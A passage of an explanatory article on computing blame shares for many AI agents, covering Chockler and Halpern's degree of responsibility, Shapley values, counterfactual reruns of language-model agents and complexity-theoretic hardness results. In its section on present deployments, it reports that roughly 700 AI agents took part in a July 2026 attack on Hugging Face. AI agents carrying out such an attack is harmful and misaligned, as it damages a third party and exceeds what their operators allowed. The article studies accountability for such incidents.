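# Computing blame shares for many AI agents: cost, approximation and the effect of error on deterrence

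## Two measures of blame and what it costs to apply them

Blame attribution is the formal study of how to divide responsibility for an outcome among the agents whose actions led to it. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long studied this question for people. It now also arises for AI agents, which are programs, most of them built on language models, that carry out long sequences of actions such as paying refunds, editing code or sending messages to one another. When many agents contribute to one harm, an operator or regulator would need a number for each agent's share of the blame to penalise it in proportion, whether through a fine on its owner or a lower reward in training.

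The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value can each express an agent's blame as a number. Chockler and Halpern defined the degree of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), building on work on the meaning of causation. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Computing either one requires working out, for many different sets of agents, whether the harm would still have happened if those agents had acted differently. The number of sets grows very fast with the number of agents, so a penalty scheme for a large system would have to use estimates. These would contain errors, which might change an agent's incentive to avoid harm.

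### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

A claim about what would have happened needs a model of what depends on what. A structural causal model is a set of equations giving each variable's value in terms of the others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates it with a forest fire. Let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes, $MD$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and $FF$ be 1 if the forest burns. If either source is enough to start the fire, the equation is $FF = \max(L, MD)$; if the wood is so wet that it takes both, it is $FF = \min(L, MD)$. Each equation sets the variable on its left, like an assignment in a computer program. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for $MD$ with $MD = 0$, keeps the background conditions the same and solves the remaining equations.

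The obvious test for a cause is whether the harm would have gone away without it. This test breaks down when there is more than enough cause to go round. With lightning, a match and dry wood, neither source passes, since the other would have started the fire alone. Chockler and Halpern, who build on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, get round this by running the test under a contingency, a set of changes to other variables under which the harm comes to depend on the agent's action. Take away the lightning and the match becomes decisive. The degree of responsibility measures how far the actual situation is from such a contingency:

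$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes in a contingency that makes the agent's action decisive. An action that is not a cause gets 0. In the dry forest the match has degree 1/2, because one other thing must change first. In the wet forest it has degree 1.

A further condition limits which contingencies count. The harm must still occur when the changes are in place and the agent acts as it actually did, and it must keep occurring when any of the variables on the path from action to harm return to their actual values. The result in the rock-throwing case below depends on this condition.

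The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but an agent that could not have known them may deserve less blame. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, each weighted by its probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which kind he has. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10, because each faced one chance in ten of being the killer. If the man with the live bullets had been certain that his rifle held blanks, he would still have degree of responsibility 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

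Whose beliefs to use is a separate choice. A doctor who never learned of a drug's side effects has blame 0 given what he believed, but much more given what he ought to have known. This choice affects the amount of computation less than the need to average over many situations, each with its own degree of responsibility to compute.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value starts from a blame game, a function $v$ that gives, for each group $S$ of agents, the harm that would have been avoided had that group behaved properly and the others acted as they did. An agent's marginal contribution to a group is the extra harm avoided when that agent joins it. Now imagine adding the agents one at a time, in some order, to the group that behaves properly. The Shapley value is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all orders. For $n$ agents, written as a sum over groups:

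$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. If the harm is all or nothing, each order has one pivotal agent, whose addition prevents the harm. An agent's Shapley value is then the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) applies this formula to teams of agents that act over many time steps. It restates, for that setting, a known theorem that the Shapley value is the only way to divide blame that meets three conditions. The shares add up to the whole loss (efficiency), agents with equal effects get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when those rise.

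The formula does not define "behaved properly". In Triantafyllou and colleagues' version, a group behaves properly when it follows the best policy available to it, given what everyone else is doing, and the harm is the shortfall in the team's expected return. A legal scheme would more likely compare conduct with a fixed standard of care. The choice affects how much computation is needed, because finding the best policy for a group is a planning problem that has to be solved separately for every group.

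### Eleven agents

Chockler and Halpern's main example, an election with eleven voters, applies directly to a harm that occurs if at least six of eleven agents act.

If all eleven act, no agent is decisive alone. Five others would have to hold back before the harm depended on any one of them, so $k = 5$ and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. To find the Shapley value, we add the agents one by one to the group that behaves properly. The harm disappears when the sixth joins and leaves only five acting. Each agent is sixth in one eleventh of the possible orders, so each has a share of 1/11. The formula gives the same result. There are 252 groups of five among the other ten agents, each with weight 1/2,772, and 252/2,772 is 1/11.

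If exactly six act, any one of them could have prevented the harm alone, so $k = 0$ and each of the six has responsibility 1. In the blame game, the pivotal agent is whichever of the six comes first in the order, so each has a Shapley share of 1/6. The five that did nothing get 0 on both measures.

| Agents that act | Degree of responsibility, each | Total | Shapley share, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
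| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 | 1 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the harm. If the harm is $660,000 and each agent is charged that amount multiplied by its blame score, the penalties based on degrees of responsibility total $3.96 million when six agents act and $1.21 million when eleven do. Those based on Shapley shares total $660,000 in both cases. The choice of measure therefore changes the total penalty as well as how it is divided. Whether overcharging is a fault depends on how penalties affect behaviour, which is discussed later.

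Rescaling the degrees of responsibility to sum to one would reproduce the Shapley shares here, but only because the agents are interchangeable. Suppose instead that a harm requires agent A and at least one of B and C to act, and that all three do. The degrees of responsibility are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the Shapley value gives more weight than the rescaled degrees do to the fact that A's action was necessary.

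### How far the numbers depend on the model

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. In the simplest model, the bottle shatters if either of them throws. Suzy's throw is decisive only if Billy doesn't throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2, and by symmetry so is Billy's.

Chockler and Halpern prefer a model with two more variables, one for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In this model, Billy's throw is not a cause. It is decisive only if Suzy's throw is removed, and then the further condition on contingencies fails, because the bottle survives when "Billy's rock hits" is returned to its actual value, which is no. Suzy's degree of responsibility rises to 1, because with Billy's throw and Billy's miss held at their actual values, which requires no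 changes, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws.

That last contingency is odd because Billy throws with perfect aim and misses, even though Suzy doesn't throw. If the modeller rules out such settings as unreasonable, the best remaining contingency is the one in which Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree of responsibility returns to 1/2. The same throw therefore gets 1/2 or 1, depending on which variables and contingencies the modeller allows. In a variant where Suzy thinks four situations equally likely, restricting the contingencies also lowers her degree of blame from 5/8 to 1/2.

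The Shapley value is the same in both models. It is computed by varying only who throws and checking only whether the bottle survives, and in either model the bottle survives if and only if neither throws. Suzy and Billy therefore get 1/2 each. The drawback of this stability is that Billy gets half the blame for a bottle his rock never touched.

Halpern accepts that there may be no "right" model and sees it as an advantage of the definition that people must then argue about which model describes the world better, as they already do in court. This is harder to accept in a penalty scheme, because an error in the model can change an agent's share by a factor of two even when shares are computed exactly, and more computing won't remove it. The two approaches can also be combined. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites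 earlier work that builds the Shapley value into structural models.

### The price of one evaluation

The unit of work for both measures is the evaluation, which is one computation or rerun that finds what would have happened under one set of changes. In a logical model, an evaluation takes almost no computation. For the eleven agents, it means adding eleven zeros and ones and comparing the sum with six.

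In a simulator, finding out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently means rerunning part of the history. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) replace the agent's action with another, then regenerate everything downstream while holding the random influences at the values they had in the real run.

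The second step is difficult because observed frequencies don't determine what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent took a gamble with an even chance of disaster, and disaster followed. A different gamble with the same odds would also have led to disaster if a single coin flip decides both outcomes, but only half the time if each gamble has its own coin flip. Both models fit every frequency anyone could observe, yet they give different counterfactuals. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a particular class of models, and they warn that this choice can significantly affect claims about causes.

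The evaluator has no equations for a language-model agent's decisions and so has to rerun the agent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes the usual procedure, which is to delete or replace one event, rerun from that point and compare the outcomes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats the run as a structural causal model in which the language model is one of the mechanisms. Because a language model's output is partly random, a single rerun shows only one of the possible outcomes. Shah therefore reruns each case $K$ times and defines the value of a group of steps as the probability of a bad outcome when those steps are held fixed. Setting the sampling temperature to zero does not remove the randomness, because the output of hosted models still varies with rounding and with how the provider batches requests.

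Estimating probabilities from repeated runs multiplies the computation required. If an outcome's true probability is one half, an estimate from five reruns has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes a hundred reruns.

Comparing a rerun with the original run can also mislead, because a rerun from an early step redraws every later decision. A harmless early step can then seem to matter only because the agent got a second chance at the decision that caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. In its benchmark, a simulated back office for an online shop, it restores the exact state before a chosen step, checks that every recorded observation is reproduced byte for byte, inserts a replacement action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action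 and takes the difference between the two success rates. A single intervention thus requires ten continuations, on failed runs that average 66 steps and reach 152.

Canale and Soulis could also discard awkward cases. They began with 78 failures that the agents had repeated on at least two of three fresh attempts, and kept the 62 in which replaying the original action led to success at most one time in five. An authority dealing with a real harm cannot discard the case, and it cannot always restore the conditions that existed before the action. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Once an agent has sent a payment or an e-mail, the authority can rerun the case only if someone has built a copy of the surrounding systems.

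### Agents, actions and the size of present systems

The total computation depends on how much each evaluation takes, the number of agents and the number of actions. Eleven agents form 2,048 groups, and each added agent doubles that number. There can be far more actions than agents. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats each action in a run as a player with its own share, so even one agent with a long run poses a large problem. In work on actual causation, Triantafyllou and colleagues studied a card game in which the agents take 12 actions in total. They counted any set of actions that passed the test as a cause, and found at least 13 causes in most games. Shah gives an example, similar to the six-agent case but within a single run, where assessing actions separately goes wrong. When two steps produce a failure only jointly, testing each alone makes each look fully responsible,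 and the effects sum to about 2.

Present deployments are large on every count. The best-documented harm caused by many AI agents is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents launched, roughly 1,200 communicated with one another, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 took part in the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and estimates that it spent roughly $400,000 on model usage. The investigation aimed to establish what the agents did and why, which anyone dividing the blame would first need to know. They would also have to decide whether to include the 500 or so agents that communicated but did not attack.

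The numbers are larger still in ordinary operation. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports the company's own figures for its main internal platform. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time, and there were more than a billion decisions over the month, or more than 33,000 for each agent running at a given time.

With the 700 participants and the ten continuations per intervention that Canale and Soulis use, it takes 7,000 reruns to find out what would have happened had each agent alone held back. Each rerun would have to include every other agent that might have responded differently. Doing the same for each of the 70,000 messages and files takes 700,000 reruns. If the harm had as many surplus causes as the one with all eleven agents acting, every single-agent test would give the same result, that the harm still happens.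 Telling the agents' shares apart would then require evaluations that change many agents at once.

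## Why exact computation is hard

The degree of responsibility depends on the smallest contingency that makes the agent decisive, so computing it is an optimisation problem. The Shapley value depends on every group of agents, each group with its own weight, so computing it is a counting problem, and counting problems are generally harder.

### A ring of five agents and one outsider

Suppose six agents took part in leaking a customer database. Agent X has the administrator's password and can leak the data alone. The other five are arranged in a ring, and each has part of a key that works only with a neighbour's part. The leak happens if X acts or if any two neighbours act.

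X's action becomes decisive once no two neighbours in the ring both act. The ring has five neighbouring pairs and each agent belongs to two, so two agents holding back can break at most four pairs. Three are enough, for example agents 1, 3 and 4, so $k = 3$ and X's degree of responsibility is 1/4. For agent 1 to become decisive, X and two other agents, such as 3 and 4, must hold back so that every remaining pair includes agent 1. That also takes three changes, so each ring agent's degree is 1/4 as well.

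The Shapley values are not equal. In the blame game, a group prevents the leak only if it contains X and enough ring agents to break all five pairs. Put the six agents in a random order. X is equally likely to come in any of the six positions, and it is pivotal if the ring agents ahead of it already break every pair. Two or fewer never do, three do in 5 of the 10 possible trios, and four or five always do. X's share is therefore

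$$\frac{0 + 0 + 0 + \tfrac12 + 1 + 1}{6} = \frac{5}{12}.$$

The five ring agents split the other 7/12 equally, so each gets 7/60. If the harm is $660,000, X pays $275,000 and each ring agent pays $77,000. Charging by degree of responsibility would make each of the six agents pay $165,000.

An evaluator can find X's degree by ruling out the 16 sets of two or fewer ring agents and stopping at the first trio that works, but has to know how many trios work to find X's Shapley value.

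### The number of groups

With the sum over groups, the evaluator does not have to go through every order of the agents. Evaluating each group once is enough to compute all the agents' shares. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) uses the same sum to divide blame for the answers to database queries.

| Agents | Orders | Groups | Time at one minute per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 | 17 hours |
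| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 1,073,741,824 | about 2,000 years |
| 1,200 | 6 × 10^3175 | 1.7 × 10^361 | 3 × 10^355 years |

The number of agents in the last row is roughly the number that communicated with one another in the Hugging Face attack. More computing power helps only to a limited extent. A thousand machines working in parallel would cut the time for thirty agents to about two years, but adding ten agents would cancel that gain. If the evaluator has a logical model and can perform a million evaluations a second, thirty agents take 18 minutes and fifty take 36 years.

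These figures are for an evaluator that goes through every group. A cleverer method might not need to, and complexity theory studies when such methods can exist.

### Finding one smallest contingency

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the computing time grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P, and counts as efficiently solvable, if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size (polynomial time). The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. One such question is whether X's degree of responsibility is at least 1/4. The proof is a list of at most three agents, and checking it takes two evaluations in which those agents hold back. The leak must happen when X acts but not when X also holds back.

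Finding the list can be far harder than checking it. The hardest questions in NP are the NP-complete ones, and an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every question in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Extending the ring example to other networks shows why computing degrees of responsibility has this difficulty. In any network of agents, suppose the harm happens if X acts or if two linked agents both act. A contingency for X must then include at least one agent from every linked pair. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cover, and Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a network has a vertex cover of a given size is NP-complete. X's degree of responsibility is $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the size of the smallest vertex cover, so a fast method for computing degrees would also solve the vertex cover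 problem quickly on every network. This kind of argument, called a reduction, turns any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one.

The same argument applies to harms that need more than two agents. Suppose a leak can happen by several routes, and each route requires all of its agents to act. X's contingency must then contain at least one agent from every other route, and finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem. Vertex cover is the special case in which every route has two agents.

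*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, proves hardness with an almost identical construction. It starts from cliques, which are sets of points all linked to one another. In the ring, no two neighbours can both go on acting. If we link non-neighbours instead, the agents that go on acting must form a clique. For a ring of five, the new links form another ring of five, in which the largest clique has two members, so at most two agents can go on acting and at least three must hold back.

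The degree itself is a number, so one yes-or-no question is not enough to find it. To measure how much harder this makes the problem, theorists imagine an oracle, a device that answers any question of a given class in one step, and count the queries to it. Chockler and colleagues use the oracle for a binary search. For X in the ring example, $k$ could be anything from 0 to 5, or there could be no contingency at all, which makes seven possibilities. The search goes as follows:

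- Are two changes enough? No, so $k$ is 3, 4 or 5, or there is no contingency.
- Are four changes enough? Yes, so $k$ is 3 or 4.
- Are three changes enough? Yes, so $k = 3$ and the degree is 1/4.

Each answer in the binary search roughly halves the range, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of agents and is 11 for 1,200 agents. Chockler and colleagues prove that computing the degree in binary models, where every variable has two possible values, is complete for $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$, the class of functions computable in polynomial time with $O(\log n)$ queries to an NP oracle. "Complete" means that the binary search is enough and that the problem is as hard as any in the class.

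Even eleven queries can take a lot of computation, because no real oracle exists and a computer has to answer each query by other means. With 1,200 agents, the query "are five changes enough?" covers about 2 × 10^13 sets of exactly five other agents.

### How the definition of a cause changes the difficulty

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause has three versions, which differ in the contingencies they allow. Chockler and Halpern based the degree of responsibility on the original 2001 version. One of its conditions must hold whichever variables on the path from action to harm are returned to their actual values. With 20 such variables, there are more than a million combinations to check.

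A computer may therefore no longer be able to check a proposed contingency efficiently. The question is now whether there is a contingency under which the harm persists for every combination of path variables. Questions of this form, which ask whether some choice makes a checkable condition hold for every combination of other choices, make up the class $\Sigma_2^P$. This is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and NP is the first. Even with an NP oracle, nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest questions in $\Sigma_2^P$.

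Chockler and Halpern report that Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that deciding whether an action is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete in binary models and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete in general ones. Chockler and Halpern then showed that computing the degree in general models takes the same binary search with a $\Sigma_2^P$ oracle. They prove that no easier method suffices by encoding a minimisation problem. Given a logical formula with two sets of variables, the problem is to find the smallest number $m$ of variables in the first set that can be made true so that the formula holds whatever the values of the second. From the formula they build a causal model in which a chosen variable has degree $1/(m+2)$.

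Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that the result for binary models relies on dropping the condition on path variables, which they say makes no difference in those models. But all the variables in the more detailed model of Suzy and Billy's rocks are binary, and without that condition Billy's throw would count as a cause. The problem doesn't arise when the harm depends directly on who acts, as in the ring example, because there are no variables in between to restore. The vertex cover argument applies to those harms without dropping the condition.

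If A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with a different gun, the original definition makes A's loading a cause of the death, through the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't. Halpern and Pearl updated the definition in 2005 because of cases like this. The updated definition also requires the harm to persist when only some of the contingency's changes are made. If C holds back and B still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause. An agent that prepares credentials nobody uses is in a similar position to A.

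Under the updated definition, a cause can consist of several actions together, so the evaluator must check that the whole set passes the test and that no smaller part of it does. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues introduced the class $D_2^P$ for such paired questions, where the answer to one $\Sigma_2^P$ question must be "yes" and the answer to another must be "no". They proved that deciding causality is $D_2^P$-complete in general and $\Sigma_2^P$-complete if the cause is a single variable. Both results also hold in binary models, so restricting variables to two values no longer makes the problem easier.

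*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a version that is easier to compute. In this version, a contingency can hold other variables only at their actual values. Deciding causality is then NP-complete for single-variable causes and $D^P$-complete for joint causes. A $D^P$ problem combines one NP question whose answer must be "yes" with another whose answer must be "no".

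The 2015 version is easier to compute, but it also changes what counts as a cause. If a harm needs six agents and all eleven act, no single agent is a cause under this version, though any six together are. The degree of responsibility depends on how many other variables must be changed from their actual values before the agent's action makes a difference, and the 2015 version doesn't allow such changes. Using this version to assign blame would therefore require a new definition of degree, perhaps based on the size of the smallest joint cause that includes the agent.

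| Version and type of cause | Is it a cause? | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, binary models | NP-complete | $O(\log n)$ NP queries | parallel NP queries |
| Original, general models | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $O(\log n)$ $\Sigma_2^P$ queries | parallel $\Sigma_2^P$ queries |
| Updated, single variable | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $O(\log n)$ $\Sigma_2^P$ queries | parallel $\Sigma_2^P$ queries |
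| Updated, joint causes | $D_2^P$-complete | $O(\log n)$ $D_2^P$ queries | parallel $D_2^P$ queries |
| Modified, single variable | NP-complete | | |
| Modified, joint causes | $D^P$-complete | | |

The obvious way to compute the degree of blame is to run a separate binary search for each situation the agent considered possible. Chockler and Halpern show that an evaluator can put all the queries to the oracle at once, because the answers for one situation don't affect the questions for another. They also prove that the problem is as hard as any in the corresponding complexity class. In the models they construct for the proof, the situations' probabilities are chosen so that each situation's answer occupies its own block of digits in the degree of blame. Anyone who could compute the degree of blame could therefore read off the answers to a list of hard questions. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues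 prove the matching results for the updated definition.

All these results on blame assume that the input lists the situations one by one. An agent that is unsure whether each of 30 others will act faces more than a billion situations, and listing them would take time exponential in the number of other agents.

### Counting groups for the Shapley value

Leslie Valiant introduced the class #P ("sharp P") in 1979 for problems of counting how many proofs exist, where the corresponding NP problem is to decide whether there is at least one. Computing the Shapley value for an all-or-nothing harm is a counting problem of this kind. An agent's share is the number of orders in which it is pivotal divided by $n!$, and checking whether it is pivotal in a given order takes two evaluations.

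Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete even for weighted voting games, in which each player has a weight and a group wins if its total weight reaches a quota. Suppose several agents overdrew an account by paying refunds of different whole-dollar amounts from it, and the overdraft is the harm. An agent that paid one dollar is pivotal for a group exactly when the payments of the other agents outside the group add up to the balance. Its share therefore depends on how many sets of the other agents' payments add up to the balance, and counting these sets is #P-complete when the amounts can have many digits. Evaluating a single group only takes addition, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of groups.

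The same connection holds for the network harms of the vertex cover reduction. Suppose the network has $n$ agents besides X, and let $c_s$ be its number of vertex covers of size $s$. Anyone who knows these numbers can work out X's share directly:

$$\phi_X = \sum_{s} c_s\,\frac{s!\,(n-s)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

For the ring, the covers number five, five and one for sizes three, four and five, and the formula gives 5/12 again.

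The reverse direction proves hardness. Suppose someone has a fast method for Shapley values and uses it to count vertex covers. Add $m$ agents to the ring example that can each, like X, leak the database alone. They too must hold back before X can be pivotal, so the factor for each cover becomes $(s+m)!\,(n-s)!/(n+m+1)!$. With zero, one and two extra agents, X's share is 5/12, 13/42 and 41/168. Multiplying out the fractions gives three equations:

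$$c_3 + 2c_4 + 10c_5 = 25, \qquad 2c_3 + 5c_4 + 30c_5 = 65, \qquad c_3 + 3c_4 + 21c_5 = 41.$$

Their only solution is $c_3 = 5$, $c_4 = 5$ and $c_5 = 1$, so the ring has 11 vertex covers. For a network of $n$ agents, $n+1$ such equations always determine the counts. Valiant showed that counting vertex covers is #P-complete, so computing X's share is at least as hard as any problem in #P.

Counting the vertex covers is an example of model counting, which means counting the assignments of true and false that make a logical formula true. In this case, the formula is true when at least one agent in every linked pair holds back. Finding one such assignment is trivial, since all the agents can hold back, but counting them all is #P-complete.

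The theory also supports the claim that counting is the harder of the two problems. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a computer with an oracle for counting could efficiently answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy, which includes every question in the table of definitions. Nobody knows how to count efficiently with an oracle for the hierarchy, and most theorists think it is impossible.

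### Shapley values in games and transition systems

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, by Baier, Funke and Majumdar, uses a game tree instead of structural equations to describe what agents could have done. The tree shows every sequence of moves by the agents and by chance. One of the paper's notions of responsibility matches the blame game used here. A group is causally responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by changing its strategy while the other agents kept theirs and chance fell as it did, and no smaller part of the group could have done so. Another, forward-looking notion depends on whether the group could guarantee avoiding the outcome whatever the others did. For either notion, an agent's share is its Shapley value in the game where a group scores 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise.

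Baier and colleagues prove that checking whether a group is responsible takes polynomial time. Checking whether an individual belongs to some responsible group is in NP, which they contrast with the harder class $D^P$ for Halpern's 2015 definition. But they measure time against the size of the tree, which can be enormous. If 30 agents each choose in turn whether to act, the tree has more than a billion endpoints, even though structural equations could describe the same situation in a few lines.

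The Shapley value can be hard to compute even when the game tree is small. In one such game, chance first picks either X or one of the linked pairs in a network. The harm happens if X is picked and acts, or if a pair is picked and both members act. A group can guarantee that the harm is avoided only if it contains X and at least one member of every pair. These are the same groups as before, so the forward-looking shares for the ring are again 5/12 and 7/60. The tree for the ring has only 17 endpoints, and for larger networks it grows in proportion to the number of links, but computing the shares would still solve the vertex cover counting problem.

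Software verification raises a similar problem. A transition system describes a program as a set of states and the possible moves between them. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) treats the states as players. A group of states scores 1 if it can ensure that the program meets its specification by choosing the moves out of its own states, whatever moves the other states make. Scoring a group therefore means solving a two-player game, and the Shapley value still averages over groups of states.

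*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey, notes that the numbers a responsibility measure assigns may have no meaning on their own but can still rank events by how much they mattered. A ranking may be enough for an engineer deciding where to look for a fault, but a penalty scheme multiplies each number by a sum of money, so the numbers themselves must be right.

### Approximate degrees and the work on databases

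An approximate degree might be good enough for a penalty, but computing one is still hard. Much of what is known about this difficulty for particular kinds of harm comes from research on databases, where the rows of a table represent the agents and a query's answer represents the harm. A row's contingency is a set of other rows whose deletion makes the answer depend on that row.

The ring can be written as a database query. One table lists the agents that acted, another lists the neighbours, and the query checks whether any two neighbours both acted. Deleting an agent's row from the first table represents that agent holding back. The query's resilience is the smallest number of deletions that changes the answer from yes to no. Without X, and with the table of neighbours held fixed, the resilience is 3.

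Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, studied conjunctive queries, which ask whether a database contains rows that jointly meet a list of conditions. They found that an ordinary query can identify all the causes of an answer, but that computing the degree of responsibility takes polynomial time for some queries and is NP-complete for all others. So for harms that can be expressed as conjunctive queries, an investigator can easily identify which agents are causes but may be unable to compute how responsible each one is.

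Later work revised and extended the classification:

- *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) shows that any resilience problem can be turned into a responsibility problem. A low resilience doesn't imply high responsibility, though. In one of its examples, deleting a single row changes the answer, yet another row needs a contingency of two, and adding more rows can make that contingency as large as one likes.
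- *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) recounts that later research corrected the division between easy and hard queries for responsibility. Researchers have also extended the classification for resilience to some queries that use one table twice, as the ring query does.
- The same paper cites a proof that, for a certain fixed query, computing responsibility is complete for the class with $O(\log n)$ NP queries.

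The last result matters for AI incidents because it shows that the problem can be hard even when the rule for what counts as harm is short and fixed and only the record of who did what grows.

These theorems concern exact degrees, but the vertex cover reduction also limits how well degrees can be approximated, because an approximate degree for X gives an approximate size for the smallest cover. One simple method repeatedly picks a linked pair not yet covered and adds both members, and it never overestimates the size by more than a factor of two. On the ring it picks two pairs and stops with four agents, so it estimates X's degree as 1/5 instead of 1/4. Irit Dinur and Samuel Safra proved in 2005 that guaranteeing a factor below about 1.36 is NP-hard. When the smallest cover is large, the 1 in $1/(1+c)$ has little effect, so the same limit applies to the degree.

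Approximation is harder for harms with longer routes. Dinur and David Steurer showed in 2014 that it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest hitting set to within a factor much below the natural logarithm of the number of routes. That logarithm is about 7 for 1,000 routes, although the result concerns large inputs.

*A Unified Approach for Resilience and Causal Responsibility with Integer Linear Programming* (2022) puts both problems in a form that general optimisation software can handle. For the ring, each agent gets a variable that is 1 if it holds back and 0 if it acts, the two variables in every neighbouring pair must add up to at least 1, and the software minimises the total. Allowing fractional values (a linear relaxation) makes the problem efficiently solvable. The minimum is then 2.5, with every variable at one half. Since a real contingency contains a whole number of agents, it must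 have at least three. Rounding up gives the right answer here, but in general the relaxation gives only a lower limit on the contingency's size and so an upper limit on the degree.

All these limits concern relative error. Absolute error can be bounded in polynomial time by checking only contingencies with up to a fixed number of changes. Suppose an evaluator checks every contingency with up to nine changes and finds none that works. The degree is then at most 1/11, so an estimate of zero is wrong by at most about 0.09. This check can still be impractical, because with 1,200 agents there are more than 10^22 sets of nine others. Small absolute errors can also add up. If each of 1,200 agents has a degree of 1/600, estimating all of them as zero would remove the whole penalty, although each estimate would be wrong by only 1/600.

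### What the hardness results leave open

The hardness theorems show that no efficient method can compute exact blame shares for every possible harm, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory are right. They don't show how often real incidents have the complicated structure used in the proofs. Some cases are easy to work out by hand. For example, if 1,200 interchangeable agents act and 600 would have been enough to cause the harm, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/601 and a Shapley share of 1/1,200.

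Chockler and colleagues were fairly optimistic about practice because checking all contingencies up to any fixed size $k$ takes polynomial time, and they expected small values of $k$, such as 2 or 3, to matter most in verification. Their optimism is realistic for a logical model. With 1,200 agents there are 718,201 sets of two others, which a computer can check in seconds if each evaluation takes a microsecond. But if each set needs even one rerun lasting a minute, checking them all would take about 500 days.

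They also give a linear-time method for formulas in which each variable appears only once. The ring's rule is not such a formula, because each ring agent appears in two pairs. Treating an agent's part in each pair as a separate agent would put the rule in this form, but it would also change the answer. The five pairs would no longer share members, so X would need a contingency of five, and its degree would fall from 1/4 to 1/6. Other kinds of structure make Shapley values easy to compute.

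In another respect, the theorems understate the difficulty for AI agents. They assume that someone has written down the rule connecting actions to harm, but with language-model agents the evaluator often has only reruns to go on. Take the harm that needs six of eleven agents, and suppose that when one particular group of six holds back, the other five might find another way to cause it. Only a rerun with that group holding back would reveal this, so to be certain of the exact Shapley values, the evaluator has to test all 462 groups of six. With thirty agents and a harm that fifteen must hold back to prevent, there are 155 million groups to test, which would take nearly 300 years at one minute per rerun. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP.

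Yet the exception would change no agent's Shapley value by more than 1/2,310. Computing the exact value takes many evaluations because every group affects it, but each group of six affects it very little. A single group can change the degree of responsibility far more. Suppose one of the 2,048 evaluations wrongly indicates that the harm disappears when only agents 1 and 2 hold back. Their Shapley values rise from 1/11 to 1/10, but their degrees of responsibility rise from 1/6 to 1/2 because the false result looks like a contingency with a single change.

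## Finding degrees of responsibility by search

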